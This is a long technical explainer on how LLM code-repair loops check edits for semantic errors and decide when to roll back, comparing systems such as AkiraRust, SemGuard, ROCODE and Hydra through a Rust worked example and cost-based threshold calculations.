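A semantic check needs some idea of what the code should do. The compiler and Miri don't supply one, so it has to come from another source, such as a test, a description of the task or a model's prediction of what the developer wanted.

Compiler writers use "semantic error" for an error that depends on context rather than grammar, such as an undeclared variable or a mismatched type, while many repair researchers use it for code that compiles but does the wrong thing. A system that catches semantic errors in the compiler writers' sense may therefore miss the half-length loop.

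### What each kind of check needs

| Check | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Code that builds, and tests that reach the edit | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Wrong results on other inputs |
| Tests generated for the repair | Code that builds, and a source for the expected results | Wrong results on new inputs | Mistakes that the tests share with the patch |
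| Learned evaluator | Many labelled examples, and a task description | Mistakes like those in its training data, even in unfinished code | Unfamiliar mistakes and logic spread over several files |
| Model acting as judge | A task description and the code | Anything a careful reader might notice | Whatever the model misreads |
| Program analysis | The rules of the language or library | Invalid code | Valid code that does the wrong thing |

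A big advantage of existing tests is that developers wrote them before the model made its edit, so they can't contain its mistakes. In the middle of a repair, their results need interpretation. If a test passed before the edit and fails after it, the edit probably broke something. If it failed both times, the original bug may still be there. If the model is halfway through renaming a function, the code won't build, even though the edits so far are sound.

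Program analysis is fast and rarely raises a false alarm, but it covers a narrow class of faults. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python checker that never runs the generated code. It parses the code into a syntax tree, loads the libraries the code imports, lists the functions they contain and flags calls to anything else. On 200 short snippets, it caught 141 of the 161 faulty ones and flagged none of the 39 valid ones, all in under 0.2 seconds. The faulty snippets contained the kinds of fault the tool targets, and 39 valid examples are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

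The same tool also corrects what it finds, which can make matters worse. In one case it changed the misspelt `np.arrya` to `np.array`, the nearest real name, when the task needed `np.mean`. The original would have crashed at once, but the corrected version calls a real function that does the wrong job, which is much harder for a repair loop to detect.

Using a model as the judge takes the least preparation. The model is given the task description and the code, and is asked whether the code does what the task requires. It doesn't run the code, so its verdict is a prediction, and the quality of that prediction depends on what the model can compare the code with. *SemGuard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used the model DeepSeek-V3 to find the faulty line in wrong programs. Its answers were often unreliable when it was shown a wrong program next to a nearly identical correct one, so the researchers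 also told it which was which and instructed it to compare them. Judging is harder in a repair loop, where no correct version is available.

### How TestGenAgent works

AkiraRust generates its own tests. Its TestGenAgent is a model call that writes unit tests for a repaired program and runs them with `cargo test`, Rust's standard test command. AkiraRust calls it once the incorrectness scores have settled. Jiang and colleagues describe the following procedure:

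1. The agent summarises the key features of the repaired candidate.
2. It infers which points in the code the repair may have to change, such as an allocation and a deallocation that don't match.
3. It analyses these points to derive constraints from the developer's presumed intent, and turns them into conditions on the program's behaviour.
4. It produces variants of the repair, and unit tests for the behaviour it has inferred.
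5. If at least one variant passes all the generated tests, it accepts the repair.

The presumed intent is the weak point, because the agent infers it partly from the code under test. Suppose the candidate is the half-length version of `neighbour_products`. An accurate summary would be that the function multiplies each element in the first half of the slice by its right-hand neighbour and adds up the results. The loop's upper limit is the obvious point of change, and one obvious constraint is that every index must stay in range, which the half-length loop satisfies.

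The agent then needs an expected result for [1, 2, 3, 4]. The function's name suggests that every neighbouring pair counts, which gives 20, but the code returns 8. A test based on the name will expose the error. However, the procedure doesn't make the model prefer the name over the summary it has just written. If the model uses the summary, the test will expect 8 and the wrong edit will pass.

Comparing against the original function doesn't settle the question either, because it reads past the end of every non-empty slice, so its result is defined only for an empty one. Undefined behaviour causes this problem in general, since a repair loop can normally protect working behaviour by comparing the program before and after an edit, but only on inputs where the old program behaved properly.

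The acceptance rule is also safe only if the repair loop keeps the variant that passed, and the paper doesn't specify that it does. Jiang and colleagues want to allow for several legitimate repairs, which is reasonable when a developer could have changed either of two mismatched alignments. But suppose the tests are right and the variants include both the half-length loop and the correct `saturating_sub` version. The agent would accept the repair because the correct variant passes, and could still keep the half-length loop.

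Generating more variants also raises the chance that a wrong one passes bad tests. If each wrong variant had a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five independent variants passed would be 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. Variants from the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the real increase would probably be smaller. A stricter rule is to run the tests on the exact code state that the loop would keep and ignore the other variants' results.

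Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 85% for TestGenAgent. They also use it to grade the finished repairs, so AkiraRust's semantic correctness of about 92% is the share of code that passes TestGenAgent's checks. If the agent wrongly accepts a repair inside the loop, it may well accept the same repair again in the evaluation. RustBrain's 80.4% came from a different kind of test, so the two figures shouldn't be compared directly.

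### How often model-written tests are valid

Cai and colleagues had models write such tests in one of their side tasks on Java bugs. Each model saw the tests that triggered the bug and wrote a patch and additional tests. They counted a new test as valid if it failed on the buggy program and passed on the developers' fix. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Tests written | Valid | Approximate number valid |
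|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,102 | 30.5% | 641 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,369 | 34.6% | 474 |
| GPT-5 | 591 | 48.4% | 286 |

More than half of every model's tests were invalid, even though each model had working tests for the same bug as examples. GPT-5 had the highest proportion of valid tests but wrote far fewer tests, and Claude produced more than twice as many valid ones. Which model is more useful depends on whether the repair loop can filter out invalid tests.

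It can filter out many of them. Cai and colleagues inspected 269 of the tests by hand and found faults in 185. The table groups their fault categories by what a loop could detect without the developers' fix.

| Fault in the test | Count | Can the loop notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | 64 | Yes |
| Passes on the buggy program as well as the fix | 56 | Yes, by running it on the buggy program |
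| Expects the wrong output or exception | 34 | No |
| Checks only part of the affected behaviour | 13 | No |
| Agrees with the model's patch but not with the developers' fix | 9 | No |
| Fails for an unrelated reason, such as bad setup | 8 | Sometimes |
| Other | 1 | Yes, because it didn't compile |

Compiling each test and running it once on the buggy program would remove 121 of the 185 faulty tests, raising the share of sound tests in the sample from 31% to 57%. The exact categories are less certain than the total, because the annotators' initial agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.49).

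The 56 tests that pass on both versions don't expose the bug, but they are still worth keeping because they record behaviour that the developers' fix didn't change. Cai and colleagues point out that they can serve as regression tests, which catch an edit that breaks something that used to work. Forty-six of them left out a condition needed to trigger the bug. For example, a function in the Mockito library mishandled the comparison of an object with itself, but Claude's test only tried comparisons involving `null`.

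### When a wrong test agrees with a wrong patch

Cai and colleagues could run every test on the developers' fix. A repair loop has only the buggy program and the model's patch, so only the first two columns of the following table are available to it.

| Buggy program | Model's patch | Developers' fix | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | A sound test supports the patch |
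| Fails | Passes | Fails | A wrong test agrees with a wrong patch |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | A sound test exposes a wrong patch |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | A broken test rejects the patch |
| Passes | Fails | Passes | A regression test catches damage |

The repair loop cannot distinguish the top two rows. A test that expects 8 for [1, 2, 3, 4] belongs in the second row. It fails on the original function when run under Miri, passes on the half-length loop and would fail on the correct version. In the repair loop, this test would go from failing to passing, which is also the result expected from a successful repair.

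Nine of the inspected tests, a small share, clearly belonged in the second row. Another 13 passed on both patches but covered only part of the behaviour, and in those cases the model's patch failed the developers' tests. The loop would have counted all 22 as support for a wrong patch.

The model wrote the patch first and the tests afterwards, so one misunderstanding of the bug could shape both and make them agree. When DeepSeek's patch passed the developers' tests, 50.0% of its own tests were valid, compared with 25.8% when the patch failed. Model-written tests are therefore least reliable when the patch is wrong, which is when they are most needed. They are still of some use then, since between 25.8% and 42.7% of the tests that came with failing patches were valid, depending on the model.

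A builder can weaken the link by generating tests before the patch exists, or in a separate call that never sees it. Cai and colleagues didn't test either arrangement. Another option is to compare the edited function with a simpler version that is easier to get right. For `neighbour_products`, such a test might look like this:

```rust
#[test]
fn agrees_with_simple_version() {
    let cases: [&[i32]; 4] = [&[], &[1, 2], &[1, 2, 3], &[1, 2, 3, 4]];
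    for v in cases {
        let expected: i32 = v.windows(2).map(|w| w[0] * w[1]).sum();
        assert_eq!(neighbour_products(v), expected);
    }
}
```

`windows(2)` yields every neighbouring pair, so the simple version has no loop limit to get wrong. The half-length loop fails on [1, 2, 3].

A test can sometimes check a general property instead of an expected result. Reversing a slice doesn't change which elements are neighbours, so it shouldn't change the sum, but the half-length loop returns 8 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and 18 for [4, 3, 2, 1]. Both tests still depend on somebody knowing that the function should use every neighbouring pair, but that knowledge comes from the function's purpose, not the patch.

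### Checks made while the model is still writing

All the checks so far run on a finished edit. A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the edit before any test runs. Some systems check the unfinished code and send the model back to an earlier point if they find a mistake.

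SemGuard uses a small trained model to score the code after each line. *ROCODE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system from a different group than AkiraRust's, checks code with a compiler and test runs. *Hydra* (Du, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) runs a compiler alongside the model so that checking doesn't delay code generation.

| | SemGuard | ROCODE | Hydra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the check | Evaluator trained on 114,098 labelled fragments | Compiler, test runs and a check for repetitive code | Modified Clang compiler for C and C++ |
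| Trigger | Score of 0.5 or below | Reported error or failed test | Compiler error |
| Retreat point | Start of the current line | Reported position, or the statement where the model was least certain | An earlier point chosen by a search policy |
| Measured gain | 30.3% to 38.1% of tasks solved | 26.7% to 57.3% of tasks solved | Up to 71% less time and 70% fewer tokens |
| Detects wrong meaning? | Yes, by prediction | Only through tests with expected outputs | No |

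The gains come from different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which system is better. The SemGuard and ROCODE evaluations, and the original Hydra evaluation, also had models write new programs rather than repair existing ones.

SemGuard is the only one of these systems that tries to detect semantic errors without running the program. Wang and colleagues built its training data from CodeNet, a collection of submissions to programming competitions. They paired wrong and correct submissions by the same user, kept pairs that were more than 90% similar, and cut both programs at the line where the error began. If several lines differed, DeepSeek-V3 picked the faulty one. They then trained the evaluator, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, to tell the two fragments apart given the problem description.

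During generation, the evaluator scores the program after every line from the second onwards. If the score is 0.5 or lower, SemGuard deletes the line, makes its first token less likely and has the model try again. It takes the first attempt that scores above 0.5. If no attempt does, it keeps the highest-scoring one and continues, so the program can still contain a line that the evaluator rejected.

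Wang and colleagues report that SemGuard works best on local mistakes, such as a comparison with a missing equals sign. The half-length loop is roughly that kind of mistake, so an evaluator trained on Rust might catch it if given a description of the function. SemGuard can miss logic that spans several functions or files, and it is less reliable on very long prompts and very short fragments.

A poor evaluator can be worse than none. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B solved 30.3% of 120 test problems without any checking. An evaluator with 770 million parameters lowered that to 28.3%, while SemGuard's 1.3-billion-parameter evaluator raised it to 38.1%, a gain of about nine problems. ROCODE solved 35.8%, fewer than three problems behind SemGuard, but took 32.5 seconds per problem compared with SemGuard's 13.0.

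Unfinished code is also hard to judge, because a later line may make it correct. To estimate false alarms, Wang and colleagues had a model complete each rejected fragment 100 times, and counted the rejection as a false alarm if any completion passed the tests. Human reviewers judged the remaining fragments. For most tasks, up to 40% of SemGuard's rejections were false alarms, while ROCODE averaged over 50%. This standard is harsh on both systems, because rolling back was probably still the right decision if only one completion in a hundred works.

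### How far back the mistake lies

A check reports where a problem became visible, which may be well after the line that caused it. Du and colleagues estimated this distance for C++ programs that failed to compile by asking a model for minimal repairs and recording where each successful repair first changed the program. In 20% to 40% of cases, a change at the reported error was enough. In another 30% to 40%, the repair had to start at least halfway back from the error to the beginning of the program.

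In one Hydra example, the compiler rejects the variable `apples` at line 22 because the model declared it inside an `if` block that had already ended. Hydra first restarts the model after line 21, just before the error, but this fails because the declaration is still in the wrong place. Hydra then goes back to line 6, and the program compiles. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) describes a similar rule for code translation, which widens the section to rewrite after repeated failures and limits the number of attempts to fix each error.

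ROCODE also starts at the reported error. If the error recurs or has no line number, it looks for the point where the model was least certain, measured by the entropy of the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

Here *p*ⱼ is the probability of the *j*th possible token at position *t*. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. ROCODE returns to the start of the statement with the highest entropy.

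Uncertainty is only a rough guide to where an error is, since a model can be confident and wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the error was in line 10, but ROCODE went back to line 3 and discarded correct code. Combining uncertainty with the location of the reported error still helped in ROCODE's own trials. It solved 57.3% of HumanEval tasks, compared with 51.2% when it always returned to the reported error, 49.4% when it always used entropy, and 50.6% when it started from scratch.

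Rolling back is also less useful if the model writes the same code again. ROCODE and SemGuard both lower the probability of the tokens they reject. Without this penalty, ROCODE's result fell from 57.3% to 50.7% and SemGuard's from 38.1% to 33.3%. The penalty requires control over the model's token probabilities, which developers using a hosted model often don't have.

### Valid code is not yet correct code

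ROCODE's results give a rough idea of how much a compiler check contributes alone. On HumanEval, the system could run the examples in each task description and compare the actual and expected outputs. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, it had a test input but no expected output. The table shows results for CodeLlama-7B when it always picks the most probable token.

| Benchmark | Compiles: plain model | Compiles: ROCODE | Passes tests: plain model | Passes tests: ROCODE |
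|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80.5% | 95.8% | 31.1% | 53.8% |
| MBPP | 82.0% | 98.7% | 35.5% | 40.5% |

ROCODE removed most of the compilation failures on both benchmarks. The share of programs that passed the tests rose by 23 percentage points on HumanEval, where the system had expected outputs, and by 5 on the other benchmark, where it didn't. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that most of the HumanEval gain came from the expected outputs. Passing HumanEval's tests still didn't prove that a program was correct. In ROCODE's best configuration, 57.3% of programs passed those tests, but only 48.2% passed a larger set of tests for the same tasks.

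Some of the headline figures for these systems are relative gains, which look larger than the changes in percentage points. ROCODE's abstract reports an improvement of up to 23.8% over the best competing method, which is a rise from 46.3% to 57.3%. SemGuard's largest reported gain, 48.92% on the LiveCodeBench benchmark, is a rise from 5.56% to 8.28%, which is below the 8.73% that ROCODE reached with the same model.

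Du and colleagues don't claim that Hydra improves correctness in this sense. It got nearly all programs to compile, using less time and fewer tokens than generating the whole program and then repairing it, but about the same share of programs worked. On tasks where the model made a compiler error, Hydra saved 71% of the time and 70% of the tokens for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. It saved 25% of the time and 27% of the tokens for the larger gpt-oss-120B, which made fewer such errors.

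*Generative Compilation* (2026) presents a system that gives models errors from Rust's compiler, which checks more than most compilers do, while they are still writing. It reports that across seven models, the share of outputs that didn't compile fell from 20.7% to 13.1%, while average functional correctness rose a little under half as much, from 59.5% to 63.0%. It also notes that weaker models often write the same faulty code again after a restart.

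A later version of Hydra, called Trellis, comes closest to a repair loop, because it works inside a coding agent that fixes issues in real projects. Trellis tolerates errors that were already in the code. It also tolerates some that look like part of an unfinished change, since the agent may call a function before defining it. Du and colleagues tested Trellis with three models on 318 tasks in C, C++ and TypeScript.

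| Change with Trellis, in percentage points | Nemotron 3 30B | Nemotron 3 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that compile | +10.5 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| Tests passed | +6.7 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| Tasks with every test passed | +1.4 | 0.0 | +1.3 |

The improvements in the first two rows were statistically significant, but those in the last row weren't. A patch that doesn't build fails every test, even if parts of it work. Getting it to build lets those parts pass their tests but doesn't correct the logic. Du and colleagues accept that Trellis does nothing about errors in solutions that already compile.

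## Scoring incorrectness and deciding when to roll back

After each check, a repair loop has to decide whether to continue from the latest code or roll back. The simplest incorrectness score for that decision is the number of reported errors.

### Counting errors

Before the next stage of a repair, RustBrain uses this score to return to the code state with the fewest Miri errors, and continues from there. Jiang and colleagues motivate this rule with the two sequences of error counts mentioned earlier, [1, 3, 4, 6, 9] and [3, 1, 5, 2, 0].

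The table shows what some simple rules would do with these sequences.

| Rule | 1, 3, 4, 6, 9 | 3, 1, 5, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back above 4 errors | Stops the run at 6 | Stops the run at 5, two edits before it would have reached 0 |
| Roll back above 5 errors | Stops the run at 6 | Lets it reach 0 |
| Roll back after a rise of more than 3 | Never stops it | Stops the run at 5 |
| Return to the best state after every edit | Returns to 1 after the first edit | Returns to 1 after the jump to 5 |

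A limit of 5 works better than a limit of 4, but this is clear only in hindsight. The rule about sudden rises does worst, because it interrupts the run that would have succeeded and does not interrupt the one that is failing gradually.

The outcome of RustBrain's own rule depends on how many edits a stage contains. If a stage is one edit long, the loop rolls back from the state with 5 errors to the state with 1 and never reaches the later states. If a stage contains all four edits, the loop finishes it with 0 errors and keeps that state. A run that rolls back early can still succeed, since the loop resumes from code with only one error and may find another way to fix it.

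*TraceCoder* (2026) gives a more detailed rule for repairing Python programs. The system scores each attempt by the number of tests it passes and keeps the best version. An attempt that passes more tests than the best version replaces it. If an attempt passes fewer tests than both the best version and the previous attempt, the system rolls back to the best version. If it passes fewer than the best version but at least as many as the previous attempt, the system continues from it. For example, if the best version passes 8 tests and the previous attempt passed 5, the next edit can build on an attempt that passes 6.

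The paper describes ties inconsistently. In its algorithm, the loop continues from a new attempt that equals the best score, but in the text, the loop reverts to the best version whenever the score doesn't improve. Ties matter because a program often needs several edits before another test passes. Continuing from a tied attempt lets the model build on progress that the score doesn't reflect, but it can also preserve a new error that the score doesn't detect. The system stops after a set number of attempts without a new best score. A higher limit raised the share of tasks solved on BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming problems, but used more computation.

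Rolling back to the highest-scoring state can be a mistake even if the score is reliable. *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded alternative repairs of Rust programs checked by Verus, a tool that tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification. *VeruSteer* scores a state by how many proof obligations Verus has verified, and breaks ties in favour of fewer errors. One program, which sums the numbers from 1 to *n*, started with 5 verified obligations and 1 error. Partway through the repair, one edit led to 6 verified obligations and 3 errors, and another led to 5 verified obligations and 2 errors. Only the second, lower-scoring state led to a fully verified program.

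That state also scored below the starting program, so a loop that always returned to its highest-scoring state would have discarded it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues tried each type of repair only once at each state, so another attempt from the higher-scoring state might have worked too. Still, a score measures the code's current quality and only roughly indicates how easily the next few edits can complete the repair.

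### AkiraRust's controller and score

AkiraRust replaces the plain error count with a weighted score and uses it inside a finite-state machine. This is a controller that is always in one of a fixed list of states and has rules for moving between them. These machine states are different from code states, since each one represents something the system can do. Jiang and colleagues define the machine by six parts,

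$$(\Sigma, S, s_0, F, \delta, \lambda).$$

Σ is the set of Rust programs that the machine can receive. *S* is the list of machine states, which has eight entries:

- the start
- four repair agents, which add assertions, modify code, replace unsafe operations or look up earlier knowledge
- rollback
- success
- failure

The machine starts in *s*₀ and ends in one of the two states in *F*, success or failure. The transition function δ determines the next state, and λ gives the code that a state outputs.

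A single step works as follows:

1. After an edit, the controller collects the number and types of undefined behaviours, along with semantic information from TestGenAgent, the agent that writes and runs unit tests.
2. If the number is zero, the controller marks the code as a "stable candidate" and sends it for verification. Otherwise, a model call labels the code with keywords for the likely faults.
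3. Another model call, FixAgent, uses these signals and a store of earlier repairs to choose the next repair agent. It also chooses whether that agent should answer quickly or reason step by step.
4. The chosen agent edits the code, and the controller collects the signals again.

The run succeeds when the code compiles and passes the semantic checks. It fails if the machine exceeds its limit on transitions.

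To decide when to roll back, AkiraRust sorts the errors into five channels at each step *t*:

$$f(t) = [U(t), G(t), I(t), L(t), C(t)].$$

*U* stands for unchecked operations, *G* for global objects, *I* for interoperability, *L* for low-level control and *C* for concurrency. The system normalises the five signals so that they are on comparable scales, and combines them into the incorrectness score

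$$E(t) = \sum_i w_i \cdot g_i(f_i(t)).$$

Here *i* runs over the five channels and *f*ᵢ(*t*) is the signal in channel *i* at step *t*. The weight *w*ᵢ sets how much that type of error counts, and AkiraRust derives it from how often such errors needed repair in the past and how severe they were. The function *g*ᵢ smooths the signal over time, so a persistent error counts more than a brief one. As written, the formula applies *g*ᵢ only to the current value, but smoothing also requires earlier values.

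Jiang and colleagues call the resulting score curve a waveform. If the score fluctuates sharply or crosses a threshold, AkiraRust stops editing and rolls back. If the score varies little from step to step, AkiraRust runs TestGenAgent to check the code's semantics, so it doesn't have to run this check after every edit.

The second trigger fires when the score settles, whatever its value. A loop stuck on the same two errors would therefore trigger a semantic check on code already known to be faulty.

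### A constructed run

This example applies the formula to the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2, 0, with made-up weights, smoothing rule and division into channels. Every error is either an unchecked operation (*U*) or a concurrency error (*C*), and the raw counts are assumed to be on comparable scales already. The smoothing rule averages each channel's current and previous counts. The last two columns give the score with both weights set to 1, and with a weight of 2 for concurrency errors.

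| Step | Errors | *U* | *C* | Smoothed *U* | Smoothed *C* | *E*, equal weights | *E*, concurrency doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

With equal weights, the score never exceeds 3.5, so a threshold of 4 would let this run reach zero errors. The same threshold on raw counts would have interrupted it. Smoothing turns the failing sequence 1, 3, 4, 6, 9 into 1, 2, 3.5, 5, 7.5, which still crosses 4 at the fourth value, so a threshold of 4 now stops only the failing run.

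Doubling the concurrency weight undoes this. The score then reaches 4.5 at step 2, and the loop rolls back two edits before it would have succeeded.

Smoothing also delays the score. In both versions, the score peaks at step 3, when the error count has already fallen from 5 to 2. With equal weights and a threshold of 3.25, the loop would roll back at step 3, just as the code was recovering.

The rule about sharp fluctuations is even harder to apply. With equal weights, the largest change in the successful run is the final fall from 3.5 to 1. Because "fluctuates" literally includes falls, a sensitive detector could roll back the edit that removed the last errors. A builder should probably count only rises in the score.

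Jiang and colleagues don't publish AkiraRust's weights, smoothing function or threshold. As the example shows, these settings can determine whether a run ends in rollback or success, so readers can't work out from the paper when AkiraRust would roll back. Someone building a similar system can reuse the general design but has to find new values for these settings.

### What the score leaves out

All five channels represent kinds of unsafe-code error, and none represents a wrong result. The half-length version of `neighbour_products` removes the out-of-range access that Miri reported, so the unchecked-operation signal falls from 1 to 0. With the smoothing above, the score falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, so the edit is a complete success by this measure.

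AkiraRust would then depend entirely on TestGenAgent to catch the mistake. If the function contained the file's only fault, the error count would be zero and the check would run immediately. But if other faults remained, the loop could make several more edits on top of the wrong sum before the score settled.

Jiang and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the score includes semantic consistency and structural soundness, and that the system logs semantic and structural information and maps it to the error signals. But the formula has only the five error channels, and they don't explain how a failed semantic check would change any of them. Semantic information may help FixAgent choose the next repair without affecting *E*(*t*). The score's stated purpose, to avoid running a semantic check on every intermediate state, supports this reading.

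A builder could add a sixth term for failed behavioural tests, but a weighted sum lets improvements in one term offset damage in another. If every failure has a weight of 1, the score falls when an edit clears two Miri errors and breaks one behavioural test. It is safer to treat a semantic failure as a veto and reject any edit that newly breaks a behaviour, however many errors it clears. The veto should apply only to tests that passed before the edit or come from a trusted source, because model-written tests are often wrong.

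A model can also assign a score that takes the code's meaning into account. *MEIC* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to repair hardware designs written in Verilog. A "scorer agent" compares each new version with the previous one and grades its completeness and overall quality. Its prompt lists readability, maintainability, robustness and compliance with coding standards. The system rolls back if the grade falls below a preset threshold. It also rolls back, whatever the grade, if the code has become much shorter, because models sometimes leave out whole sections.

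The length check is crude but useful, since it catches a common failure without relying on the model's judgement. The grading criteria are less helpful for detecting wrong behaviour, because the half-length loop is readable, follows coding standards and handles an empty slice without crashing, so it might well get a high grade. Xu and colleagues argue that the grades only need to be consistent, because the system compares versions with each other, but a scorer that always favours tidy code will keep missing mistakes in code that looks tidy.

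### Which state to return to

The AkiraRust paper describes the rollback target inconsistently. It first says that after a sharp fluctuation or a crossed threshold, the system returns to the initial code, but a few lines later it gives the target as the state with the lowest incorrectness score. Returning to the initial code would discard every edit so far, while returning to the lowest-scoring state might discard only one. The lowest-scoring state seems the more likely target, because the paper also criticises returning to the start for wasting intermediate progress.

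Its account of RustBrain also conflicts with RustBrain's own paper. Jiang and colleagues say RustBrain uses "direct rollback", which elsewhere they use to mean returning to the initial state. The RustBrain paper describes returning to the intermediate state with the fewest errors and presents this as an improvement over direct rollback. Readers therefore can't treat the comparison between the two systems as a test of one rollback target against another.

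The RustBrain paper makes a similar mistake about earlier work. It says that existing frameworks usually return to the initial state, citing MEIC and *Toward Adaptive Reasoning in Large Language Models with Thought Rollback* (2024) as examples. MEIC resumes from the highest-scored version. Thought Rollback, a method for general reasoning, has the model analyse its earlier steps and choose which one to return to.

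A third possible target is the last accepted state, meaning the latest one that passed a chosen set of checks. Gao and colleagues recommend it and call it the last-known-good checkpoint. Their loop records a new checkpoint only when a state passes the checks, so the checkpoint doesn't change if a later edit fails them or the model's response contains no usable code.

| Target | Work it keeps | Error it may keep |
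|---|---|---|
| Starting code | None | The original faults |
| Last accepted state | All edits up to the last one that passed the checks | Anything the checks missed, plus any original faults not yet fixed |
| Best-scoring state | All edits up to the best score | Anything the score doesn't measure, plus any original faults not yet fixed |

Suppose a file starts with three Miri errors, one of which comes from `neighbour_products`. The first edit correctly repairs one of the other functions, which leaves two errors. The second edit introduces the half-length loop, which leaves one. The third edit raises the count to four, so the repair loop rolls back.

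Rolling back to the start removes the half-length loop but also loses the correct first repair. Rolling back to the state with the fewest errors keeps both. The last accepted state depends on the checks. With a behavioural test on [1, 2, 3], the second edit would have failed, so the last accepted state would be the one after the first edit, which is the best available. If the only check were a lower Miri error count, the last accepted state would also contain the half-length loop.

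In this example, returning to the best-scoring version preserves the wrong edit. The half-length loop helped produce the lowest error count, so the repair loop will restore it after every failed attempt to fix the remaining error. Correcting the sum in a later edit would not improve the score, and if that edit temporarily raised the error count, the repair loop would discard it.

Rolling back to the last accepted state can also lose useful intermediate steps, because strict checks may reject them. Gao and colleagues compared an ordinary repair loop with a guarded loop that combined a checkpoint with several other safeguards. From 135 correct starting programs, the ordinary loop ended with 13 broken and the guarded loop with none. From 135 wrong ones, the ordinary loop repaired 100 and the guarded loop 93. When they replayed a larger model's recorded edits, the checkpoint rule still let through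 2 of the 69 that had broken correct programs.

A rollback target also has to come before the mistake. *Trellis* (2026), the later version of Hydra, gives each compiler error a resume limit, the latest point from which the model can restart and still fix the error, and removes later restart points on that path. This limit is strict because the model can only add new text after the restart point. A repair loop can edit any line, so it could in principle fix an old mistake from a later state, but only if something identifies the mistake for the model. If a semantic check finds that an edit changed the program's behaviour, the loop should therefore also reject every checkpoint that contains that edit, however good its score.

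These points suggest a combined rule. The loop should first exclude every state that failed a semantic check or contains an edit now known to be wrong. It can then use the error count to choose among the rest, or return to the starting code if none remain. Because the error count can rise before it reaches zero, as in 3, 1, 5, 2, 0, the loop can also explore a worse-scoring state for a few edits while keeping the safer one saved. None of the studies above tested this exact combination.

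The same choice arises when the loop runs out of attempts. MEIC starts each new iteration from the highest-scored code, but when it reaches its iteration limit, it outputs the latest code it analysed, so a better earlier version may go unused.

### Setting the threshold

A rollback threshold should reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. After a missed error, later edits may build on the wrong state, while a false alarm discards good work. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a general rule for such decisions, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

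For a repair loop, let *p* be the probability that the edits since the checkpoint introduced an error. This is different from the probability that the program contains any error at all, which stays close to 1 until the loop has fixed the original bug. Let *C*_keep be the extra cost of keeping a wrong state rather than rolling it back, and *C*_rollback the extra cost of rolling back a correct state rather than keeping it. Rolling back has the lower expected cost when

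$$p \cdot C_{\text{keep}} > (1-p) \cdot C_{\text{rollback}},$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{rollback}}}{C_{\text{rollback}} + C_{\text{keep}}}.$$

For a constructed example, measure the costs in extra revisions.

| | State is correct | State is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0 | 9 |
| Roll it back | 2 | 1 |

Keeping a wrong state adds nine revisions because the model will have to find the mistake later and redo the edits that depend on it. Rolling back a wrong state adds one revision, for another attempt. Rolling back a correct state adds two on average, because the next attempt may be worse.

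*C*_keep is therefore 9 − 1 = 8 and *C*_rollback is 2 − 0 = 2, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. If *p* is 0.3, keeping the state takes an expected 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 revisions, while rolling back takes an expected 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. The loop should roll back, even though the state is probably correct.

Elkan warns that people often measure such costs from different baselines, which makes the cost table inconsistent. Rolling back a wrong state still requires the loop to generate another revision, so it is an easy mistake to enter the cost as 0 because the decision was right.

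The formula requires *p* to be calibrated, which means that among all the states with an estimated 20% chance of error, about 20% really are wrong. An incorrectness score like *E*(*t*) isn't a probability at all. A builder can connect the two with held-out repairs, which are runs that played no part in designing the score or choosing its weights:

1. Run the loop on the held-out bugs without rollback, and save every code state and its score.
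2. Use trusted tests or the developers' fixes to label whether the edits since the checkpoint introduced an error.
3. Group the states by score and calculate the share of wrong states in each group.
4. Roll back at scores where that share exceeds the threshold from the formula.

Suppose this produces 750 labelled states. The last column shows the total extra revisions if the loop rolls back every state in that row and the rows below it, counting 2 for each false alarm and 8 for each miss.

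| Score | States | Wrong | Share wrong | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 400 | 12 | 3% | 1,306 |
| 1 to 2 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 626 |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 426 |
| Above 3 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 526 |

The share of wrong states first exceeds 20% in the third row, so the loop should roll back at scores above 2. This cut-off also wastes the fewest revisions, 426, compared with 776 if the loop never rolled back. Even with this cut-off, the loop would keep 32 wrong states and discard 85 correct ones.

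A builder could also find the cut-off directly from the last column without estimating any probabilities. Elkan recommends this kind of empirical search when a model's probabilities are inaccurate but it ranks cases in roughly the right order. The search wouldn't help with the half-length loop, because its score of 0 puts it in the same row as the safest states, and no threshold can separate states with the same score.

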